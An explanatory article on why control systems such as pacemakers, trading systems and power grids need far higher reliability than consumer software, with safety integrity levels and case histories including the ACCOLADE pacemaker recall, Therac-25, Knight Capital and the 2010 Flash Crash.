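# Safety of AI in critical infrastructure: why pacemakers, trading systems and power grids need higher reliability than consumer software

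## How a control system differs from a laptop

A control system is the hardware and software that measure a process and act on it. A pacemaker does this with a heart, an automated trading system with a market, and the computers in a grid control room with the flow of electricity. Engineers hold such systems to far stricter limits on failure than consumer software, which raises the question of whether AI used in them can meet those limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* explains why the limits are stricter. A laptop that crashes or gets hacked "may be little more than a minor nuisance", but it matters much more that an AI system does what its users want if it controls a car, an airplane, a pacemaker, a trading system or a power grid.

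The Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It offers the comparison as an example of a near-term problem, just before discussing superintelligence. The page is undated, but its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference, so the current text dates from 2017 or later. The underlying idea is older. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), which *AI Magazine* had published in 2015, named autonomous trading systems, along with vehicles and weapons, as a reason for the growing interest in software with strong guarantees.

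Control systems generally need to be more reliable than laptops because of the job their software does. A laptop crash is harmless because of what people usually do with laptops. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed ordinary Windows computers around the world, including some in hospitals and airports. Five features of the software's job matter most.

### Severity, speed, reversibility, third parties and the off switch

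The most obvious difference is the severity of a failure. A laptop failure usually means an hour of lost work. If a pacemaker stops pacing a heart that cannot keep its own rhythm, the patient can faint or die. A trading firm can lose its capital, and a grid failure cuts off light, heating and water pumps for everyone in a region. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts applications on roughly this basis. It puts recommender systems for films or restaurants at the bottom, medical, legal and financial systems in the middle, and "life-critical" systems such as pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and industrial plant at the top. Power grids are not named, but they seem to belong at the top too, because so much medical equipment runs on mains electricity. Trading belongs a step lower because the direct harm is financial.

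Failures in these systems also cause harm much faster than failures on a laptop. The same paper mentions flash crashes in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within a few minutes. A patient who depends on a pacemaker has only seconds if it fails, while a laptop user has time to read the error message, search for it and ask a colleague. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists fast operation among the conditions that make accidents with AI more likely. It also lists complexity and competitive pressure, both of which are common in electronic markets.

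Restoring service on a laptop with a recent backup more or less undoes the harm of a failure, but in a control system it often doesn't. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard source for this field's vocabulary, defines "service restoration" as the return from incorrect to correct service. Dispatchers can re-energise a grid within hours or days, but that doesn't help someone whose ventilator stopped in the meantime. Similarly, reopening an exchange doesn't bring back a firm that has already gone out of business.

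A laptop's owner also chose the laptop and suffers most of the harm if it fails. Households on a power grid never chose the software that balances it, and investors can lose money to an algorithm at a firm they have never heard of. The failure of a single pacemaker, like that of a laptop, mostly harms one person. But thousands of patients may carry the same model with the same program, so a fault in the program is present in all of their devices at once. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one fault or event disables several supposedly independent parts.

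The last difference, which probably shapes the engineering most, is whether a system has a safe state, a condition in which it causes no harm. If it does, its designers can have it enter that state at the first sign of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a train that halts, which no longer carries passengers anywhere but has failed safely. A laptop can also stop safely. A trading system can do so only in part, because its owners can stop it from sending orders but may still hold positions that lose money. Turning off a power grid, or the pacemaker of a patient who depends on it, is itself harmful. Such systems have to keep working in some form, so they need a fallback, which is a simpler controller, a procedure or a person that takes over when the main controller fails.

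### Why worse harm calls for rarer failure

Engineers usually define risk as the probability or frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a failure happens with frequency *f* and does harm *S*, and *R* is the highest acceptable risk, then *f* must not exceed *R*/*S*. Suppose people will accept losing an hour of work to a fault once a year. A fault that does ten thousand times as much harm carries the same risk only if it happens once in ten thousand years.

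Commercial aviation regulators require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing not be expected even once in the combined operating life of all airplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Dividing one failure by that many hours gives a limit of roughly one in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) per hour.

The formula is crude because it needs a single scale for deaths, money and lost electricity, and no such scale is universally accepted. It also ignores who or what causes the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who pointed out that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and thought the public would consider even 320 caused by driverless cars a disaster. The formula shows why the failure rate must fall as severity rises, and roughly how far, but the acceptable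 level remains a social decision.

### Reliable, safe and secure

A reliable system keeps working as specified, a safe one does no serious harm to its users or surroundings, and a secure one resists attack. People often use the three words interchangeably.

Avižienis and colleagues divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability for authorised users. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns what the system does to its environment, from security, which concerns what the environment does to the system. A train that stops at every doubtful signal is safe but unreliable. A pacemaker could be reliable but insecure if it paced without a fault for ten years yet accepted radio commands from a stranger.

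AI causes the most trouble when a system is reliable but unsafe. Arnold and Toner give a fictional example in which a utility uses software to decide from minute to minute how hard each of its power stations should work, with profit as the goal. During a long heat wave, prices soar, and the software ramps the stations up and down to follow them, earning the company a great deal of money. But the goal doesn't account for wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines break down and blackouts follow. The mechanism is ordinary. The software followed its specification at every step, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

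Russell and colleagues describe the gap more formally. To verify a system is to prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is wrong. In the turbine story, ψ was wrong. No further proof would have caught this, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of failure, which covers both a service that departs from its specification and one whose specification did not properly describe the system's purpose.

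### How rare is rare enough

The best-known scale for this kind of reliability comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (second edition, 2010), assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A safety function prevents or limits a specific harm, for instance by tripping an overloaded power line. For functions that work continuously or often, the level sets a band for the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rate has to be low enough to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, according to *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, by the industrial automation company Omron. For functions that act only rarely, the standard uses the probability of failure each time they are needed.

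The two right-hand columns below follow from the bands by arithmetic, at 8,760 hours to the year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in one device | Failures a year among a million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 11 to 114 years | 8,760 to 87,600 |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 114 to 1,140 years | 876 to 8,760 |
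| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 88 to 876 |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 9 to 88 |

Pacemakers and trading systems come under other rules, but the SIL bands are still a useful yardstick for them. A laptop that fails once in 10,000 hours of use will fail about once in five years for someone who works on it 2,000 hours a year, and most people would call that a good laptop. If a million pacemakers running day and night had the same failure rate, 100 of them would fail every hour. At 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour, the strict end of SIL 4, about nine would fail in a year. The acceptable failure rate is 100,000 times lower for the pacemaker than for the laptop because of the number of devices, the hours they run and what a failure does to the patient.

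These figures are long-run averages, so they don't show how failures will cluster. If all million devices share a software fault, a bad year could bring no failures for eleven months and then thousands in a day. The figures are also limited in what they measure. The machinery standard IEC 62061 has the same bands for SIL 1 to 3, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives them as limits on *random hardware* failures, which come from parts wearing out or breaking. Software doesn't wear out, but its faults are present from the day of release and cause failures when a particular input triggers them. IEC 61508 therefore also requires quality control and particular methods of design and checking, and engineers use that evidence to argue that software is good enough for a given level. It is much less clear whether anyone can show a rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

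### Fixed rules, learned components and agents

"AI in a control system" can mean several things, but most of what runs in pacemakers and power grids today is automation that follows fixed rules written by engineers. For example, a pacemaker should deliver a pulse if it senses no heartbeat within a set interval, and a relay should open a line when the current passes a threshold. Another engineer can read each rule, trace it back to the hazard it guards against and check that the program carries it out.

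A learned component, such as a model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand or one that classifies heart rhythms, gets its behaviour from training on data. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers arrive at this behaviour by experiment, using a large but limited training set, and that the component's inner workings are too opaque to give the understanding that classical assurance depends on. Arnold and Toner add that these components are especially prone to malfunction when conditions differ, even subtly, from those in the training data. This is a problem for grids and markets, where control tends to matter most on unusual days.

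AI agents built on language models take instructions in ordinary language, plan their own steps and act through other software, so one agent might read maintenance reports in the morning and propose switching operations in the afternoon. Bloomfield and Rushby treat language models separately from AI built for one function. Analysts usually look for hazards by asking what happens if each output is late, wrong or missing. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, the list may need to include "is a lie". They also warn that a system that handles natural language becomes embedded in the surrounding organisation much more deeply than its designers may notice, so a safety analysis that covers only the machine will miss much of what can go wrong.

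Many of the best-documented failures in critical systems involved no AI. Ordinary software played a part in the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket and in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, whose flight-control function, MCAS, pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Bloomfield and Rushby classify both as "system failures", in which parts that meet their own requirements interact in unforeseen ways, sometimes after one component has failed. The requirements themselves may also be wrong.

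These cases are relevant to AI even though none of them involved it. A turbine that overspeeds or a market flooded with bad orders responds to the command it receives, whether an engineer wrote the rule behind the command or a training run produced it. Small errors can already cause large harm in these systems, and AI adds a new source of errors. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in their own right. AI also makes failures harder to investigate, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. The cases are also evidence that keeping AI out of a system is not enough to make it safe.

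People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would keep learned components out of safety functions altogether, and official guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, gives this position some support. Others would let AI act as long as a simpler, verified mechanism checks its actions against fixed limits. Some would judge AI by how its measured results compare with those of the people and programs it replaces. Others expect AI to fail and would focus on building infrastructure that survives the failure. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can show a very low failure rate before deployment, whether a person or a simpler fallback can take over in time, and what changes when somebody is trying to make the system fail.

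## What happens when a pacemaker or other medical device fails

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly or pauses. A sealed case under the skin of the chest holds a battery and a small computer. One or more insulated wires, called leads, run from the case through a vein into the heart. They carry the heart's electrical signals to the case and pacing pulses back to the heart.

### How a pacemaker senses, waits and paces

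In the simplest common mode, VVI, the device senses and paces only in a ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers. With the default settings that Boston Scientific (2026) lists for its pacemakers, one cycle goes like this:

1. A heartbeat or a pacing pulse starts a timer. At the default lower limit of 60 beats a minute, the timer runs for 1,000 milliseconds.
2. For 250 milliseconds after a pulse, nothing the device senses affects the timer. Otherwise it could count the electrical aftermath of its own pulse as a heartbeat.
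3. After that, any signal on the lead above a threshold of 2.5 millivolts counts as a heartbeat. The device withholds its pulse and restarts the timer.
4. If the timer runs out first, the device delivers a pulse of 3.5 volts for 0.4 milliseconds, and the ventricle contracts.

Most sensing failures come from the threshold in step 3. If it is too high, the device misses real heartbeats and sends pulses the heart doesn't need. Many patients notice little, but in rare cases a pulse that arrives while the heart muscle is recovering from the previous beat can set off a lethal rhythm. If the threshold is too low, the device counts other electrical signals, such as those from the chest muscles, as heartbeats and withholds pulses the patient needs. Pacing also fails if a lead breaks, the battery runs out or the pulse is too weak to make the heart contract.

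The harm from a pacemaker failure depends on the patient. Many people with pacemakers have a usable heart rhythm of their own most of the time, so a missed pulse does them no harm. Pacemaker-dependent patients have no such rhythm, and their circulation stops when pacing stops. They faint within about ten seconds and can die if the pause continues.

The false signal can come from the pacemaker itself. Some models have a sensor that tracks breathing so they can pace faster during exercise. The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, warned in *Pacemakers and CRT-P* (2018) that certain Boston Scientific models could register this sensor's signal as heartbeats and stop pacing, which could cause fainting.

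### What AI does in cardiac implants

Nearly all the AI in this field works outside the pacing cycle, on data that implants send to clinics. Implants send a lot of data, but between 73% and 90% of transmissions need no action, according to *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, a study of AI for sorting alerts from pacemakers and defibrillators.

The most established use of AI is filtering false alarms from implantable monitors, which record the heart's rhythm but don't treat it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study in which Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI cut the number of alerts needing no action by 58%. This software runs in the cloud, not in the implant (Medtronic, 2022). In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared another cloud-based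 filter, from Implicity, for false alarms that the manufacturers' own filters miss.

HCPLive's *FDA-Cleared, AI-Assisted ECG Analyzer Algorithm Reduces False Positives in ICMs* (2026) describes a comparison of four manufacturers' heart monitors in 1,140 patients. When Boston Scientific's device reported a pause in the heartbeat, it was correct 70% of the time. Abbott's was correct 1% of the time, mostly because it had missed real beats. That error wastes a clinician's time when a monitor makes it, but in a pacemaker it would trigger a pulse the heart didn't need.

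A filter can also discard a real alarm, which is more worrying. According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the others to data display problems.

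Other software tries to predict heart problems. Antoun and colleagues discuss a neural network that used daily data from implants to forecast dangerous ventricular rhythms up to 30 days ahead. It had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for a traditional statistical model. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* also covers HeartLogic, an index that combines data from several sensors. In a study of 900 patients, it detected 70% of heart failure events, with a median warning of 34 days.

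The same review reports that a second tool, Triage-HF, caught only 37.3% of the hospital admissions it was meant to predict and wrongly flagged as high-risk 13.8% of the patients who were not admitted. Among patients it did not flag, 97.5% stayed out of hospital, but that figure is high mainly because admissions were rare. Together, the three figures imply that only about 3% of cases led to admission, so a tool that never flagged anyone would have been right almost 97% of the time. They also imply that only about one flag in eleven was followed by an admission. That may still be useful to a nurse deciding whom to call, but it would be a poor basis for changing a treatment automatically.

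Pacing itself still follows fixed rules, though these can be fairly elaborate. MicroPort's SafeR algorithm normally paces only the upper chambers and starts supporting the ventricles when the signal takes longer than a set limit to reach them. If it has to switch three times during exercise, it keeps supporting the ventricles until the exercise ends. Antoun and colleagues describe AI guidance for conventional pacemakers as largely investigational. They also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a pacemaker would adjust its own settings by trial and error, but only as a theoretical possibility. This would be difficult to do safely because the pacemaker would test settings, including wrong ones, on the patient's heart.

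### The ACCOLADE recalls

Fixed rules have not kept pacemakers from harming people. The clearest recent example is Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family, which includes ordinary pacemakers and CRT-Ps, devices that pace both ventricles to treat heart failure.

According to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024), the problem began in battery production, where some workers processed the cathodes in a way that led to higher concentrations of lithium salts. These could later leave too little electrolyte between the battery's electrodes, which raises its internal resistance, or impedance. The voltage drop is proportional to current times resistance, so the battery can supply the small current for everyday pacing, but its voltage sags when the device needs a burst of power, usually for radio communication. If the voltage falls below a minimum, the pacemaker's computer resets. After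 three resets in 48 hours, the device permanently enters "Safety Mode", and a separate, simpler circuit takes over the pacing.

Boston Scientific explains that the faults behind repeated resets indicate damage to the processor, program or memory, which would justify the three-reset rule's permanent switch to a backup. In the ACCOLADE devices, however, the battery was at fault, so the rule retired a working computer and left the patient on a backup that drew on the same weak battery. The backup also used more power. The energy in a pulse is proportional to its duration and to the square of its voltage, so a Safety Mode pulse takes about five times the energy of a default one. The company warned that the battery reserve might not last the three months that doctors normally have to arrange a replacement.

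Clinicians cannot change the pacing settings in Safety Mode.

| Setting | Normal operation | Safety Mode | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 60 a minute by default | 72.5 a minute | Upper and lower chambers beat out of step |
| Sensing threshold | 2.5 mV by default | Down to 0.25 mV | Muscle signals count as heartbeats and pacing pauses |
| Pulse | 3.5 V for 0.4 ms by default | 5.0 V for 1.0 ms | Muscles twitch, battery drains faster |
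| Electrodes | Chosen by the clinician | Lead tip and case ("unipolar") | More muscle signals reach the device |
| Response to a magnet | Chosen by the clinician | Off | A magnet on the chest cannot force steady pacing |

Most of these choices are defensible individually. A strong pulse makes the heart more likely to respond. Unipolar operation uses the lead tip and the metal case as its two electrodes. Boston Scientific chose it because some patients' leads lack the second electrode that bipolar operation needs. But the case sits next to the chest muscles, so unipolar sensing picks up their activity, and the sensing threshold can fall to a tenth of its usual value. A pacemaker-dependent patient who tenses those muscles may switch off their own pacing. Boston Scientific also found that isometric exercises in the clinic do not reliably show which patients are susceptible.

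About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode happened while clinicians were checking the device, because the check uses the radio. Both deaths reported by December 2024 followed switches that happened away from clinical staff. Replacing the device also carries risks. Surgeons often use an electric current to cut tissue or stop bleeding, and the pacemaker can register that current as heartbeats. Lifting the case out of the chest also removes one of the two electrodes.

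The first recall covered about 203,000 devices, all built before September 2018. Among the CRT-Ps, 2.0% had the fault within nine years of implantation. That averages about 2.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, which would fall in the SIL 2 band if every switch to Safety Mode counted as a dangerous failure. But the average is misleading because the risk was concentrated in roughly the last four years of battery life.

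FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* reported 832 injuries and two deaths by then. The agency was also investigating whether the rest of the Accolade family was at risk, as it had announced in *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024). In February 2025, it placed the recall in its most serious class.

Boston Scientific released a software fix, SMR5, in August 2025. It added a battery test and turned off the long-range radio once impedance reached a set level, before the radio's heavy load could cause resets. Within weeks the company had to warn doctors that the radio could still turn on in some circumstances, and that a nearby magnet could distort the battery test and turn the radio off unnecessarily. Boston Scientific said neither fault affected sensing or pacing and urged clinics to keep installing the update, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more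 than 1 million pacemakers*.

A second update, SMR6, followed in March 2026 and corrected both faults, along with a third that the company had found in its own testing. The recall now covered the whole family, more than 1.4 million devices according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*. According to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), SMR6 effectively removes the risk that high impedance will trigger Safety Mode in daily life. Some risk remains during clinic checks for dependent patients without remote monitoring who have certain types of device with three years or less of battery life left. Turning off the radio ends remote monitoring, and the device then needs early replacement. The company put the chance of this at 7.6% for CRT-Ps and for dual-chamber pacemakers with the larger battery, and it is working on another update.

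Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem as of 18 March 2026, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Some of the increase since the first recall may reflect more thorough reporting once doctors knew what to look for.

Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, used incident reports from the FDA's database from 2014 to 2024 to compare Boston Scientific's Safety Mode with the backup modes of two competitors, Abbott and Medtronic. Of 648 major adverse events, 537 involved pacemakers in Safety Mode. That comparison is weak on its own, because the database doesn't show how many devices of each make entered a backup mode, and the battery fault put many Boston Scientific devices into Safety Mode. The details of the fainting reports are better evidence. Safety Mode was associated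 with 354 fainting episodes, and the reports for 204 of them described withheld pacing or false sensing. The competitors' modes were associated with 71 fainting episodes, and none of those reports described either problem. Bahbah and colleagues conclude that Safety Mode may be unsafe for pacemaker-dependent patients.

An unrelated protective feature has caused the same kind of harm. Some pacemakers switch to unipolar operation when a measurement suggests that a lead is damaged. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes a patient who nearly fainted after such a switch because the pacemaker registered electrical noise from the lead as heartbeats. Two patients with long pauses needed early surgery.

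A pacemaker cannot safely shut off when a patient depends on it, so any fallback mode must continue treatment. That treatment can itself injure the patient. The fallback mode needs as much scrutiny as the normal mode, and probably more, because it runs only when something has already gone wrong.

### The Therac-25

A backup did harm in the ACCOLADE devices, but the best-known software accidents in medicine happened because a backup was missing. They involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

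The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and a filter spread out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target or filter in place. Earlier machines in the series had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from the earlier machines.

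In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and was supposed to check for edits throughout. But after the first of several short delays, it cleared the flag that triggered this check, so it missed corrections made after that. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Operators were used to frequent minor errors, and she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area, instead of the prescribed 180. The second attempt hit him again, and he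 died five months later.

This fault is a race condition, in which the result depends on the order or timing of events. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because testers type carefully, and so more slowly than an experienced operator. After a second fatal overdose at the same hospital three weeks later, its physicist and the operator practised the edit until they could reproduce the malfunction at will. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A counter that could only hold values up to 255 rolled over to zero, and the software skipped a safety check when the counter was zero.

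The Tyler fault also existed in the older Therac-20, but that machine still had its protective circuits, so the fault blew fuses and tripped breakers, and nobody was hurt. The two machines are an unusually clear comparison of software with and without an independent check.

AECL had several chances to find the problem earlier. After the first accident, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL told him it couldn't. After the second, in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure but modified the machine anyway, then claimed it was at least 100,000 times safer. When staff in Yakima reported an earlier injury, AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused it. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors almost entirely, yet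 it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong dose

The Therac-25's software mishandled a correct instruction. A controller can also work correctly but act on a false measurement, as can happen in diabetes care.

Many people with diabetes wear a small sensor that estimates their glucose level every few minutes. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low readings, and the FDA issued its own alert in early December. Abbott traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. By the time of its warning, the company had received reports worldwide of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. A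 person who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need. If this goes on long enough, glucose climbs and the blood can turn dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis.

In automated insulin delivery, a pump makes some of these decisions itself. Its controller predicts glucose levels from the latest readings and adjusts the flow of insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, stops the background flow if it predicts a level below 70 milligrams per decilitre half an hour ahead. If a patient's true level is a steady 200 but the sensor reports 65, the pump stops the insulin, which would be the correct response to a true level of 65. The patient's glucose then rises, and the insulin stays off for as long as the sensor keeps reading low. A false high reading becomes dangerous sooner, because the pump cannot remove the extra insulin it has delivered,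 and low glucose can cause seizures or unconsciousness within hours.

Testing the controller alone would not reveal this fault, since every command is correct for the reading it receives. In Russell and colleagues' terms, the assumption φ about the environment is false, so a proof about the controller's behaviour no longer protects the patient. The same is true of a learned controller, whose response to unusual readings is also harder to predict. Trials have found that automated delivery improves glucose control on average, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't help someone with a faulty sensor. A second measurement that doesn't share the fault does help, such as a finger-prick test when symptoms and readings disagree. However, the patient has to think of doing one, and has fewer reasons to when the pump usually works well.

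### Surgical navigation and the limits of incident reports

Neither the sensors nor the Therac-25 depended on AI. AI may have contributed to injuries involving the TruDi Navigation System, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether it did. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, which made TruDi and was then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

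Reuters found that the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market without AI. Between late 2021 and November 2025, after AI was added, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients are suing. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, but Reuters could not verify this.

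Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the AI and any injury.

The increase from 8 reports to 100 is about ninefold per year, but the number of reports alone doesn't show the risk per operation. If surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations per year after 2021, that risk would not have changed. Reporting habits may also have changed, especially once there were lawsuits. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to establish blame. Damage to arteries and the base of the skull is also a known risk of sinus surgery, so some of these injuries might have happened with any navigation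 system or none.

Acclarent described TruDi's machine learning as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concerned a different task, locating instruments. A fault in one function could affect the other, but somebody would have to show how. TruDi has had position errors. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes, which are scraping instruments, with one version of the software because the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change", a category that covers both ordinary code and learned components.

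Investigators would need the number of operations with each software version, and recordings from the machines that show what the surgeon saw and where the instrument really was. They could then rerun the cases with the AI turned off. Leveson and Turner could explain the Tyler accidents because a physicist and an operator had reproduced the fault on the machine. Nobody has published a comparable test of TruDi, so the reports are a good reason to investigate it but do not show that the AI injured anyone.

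## What happens when an automated trading system fails

A pacemaker makes about one decision a second, and each one concerns a single heart. An automated trading system can make thousands in the same time, and each can commit its owner's money to a deal with a stranger. A purchase or sale of shares goes through these steps:

1. The program reads market data, such as recent prices, and calculates a signal, which is a reason to buy or sell.
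2. It turns the signal into an order, which names the share, the quantity and usually the worst acceptable price.
3. A broker's computer checks the order against preset limits and sends it to an exchange.
4. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of all the offers to buy and sell that are still waiting. If the new order matches one of them, the exchange executes the trade, often in less than a thousandth of a second.
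5. A clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and works out what each owes. In the United States, shares and money change hands one business day later, which is called settlement.

The trade is binding from step 4, so a firm cannot back out during the day before settlement. Each execution adds to the firm's position, which is "long" if it owns the shares and "short" if it has sold shares it must still obtain. A firm with a $6 billion position loses $60 million for every 1% that prices move against it. Its own orders can add to the loss, because heavy buying raises the price it pays and selling the shares lowers the price it receives. A person can start the same process with a typing error, as a Citigroup trader in London did in 2022, but a faulty program can repeat its error thousands of times before anyone reads the first alert.

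### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone had started Power Peg, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

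In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

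Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg when it received orders with the reused flag, and it kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't send this information to SMARS.

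Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Restoring the previous version is a normal response to a bad update, but here that version contained the fault, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million.

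Knight had limits, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop an order. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, which the faulty orders would have used up in less than a second at that morning's average rate. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

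The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight had missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

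### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, although no major program had malfunctioned. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, and the SEC wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices had been falling all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.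 The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the sell program sold faster. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew, and by 2:45 the waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

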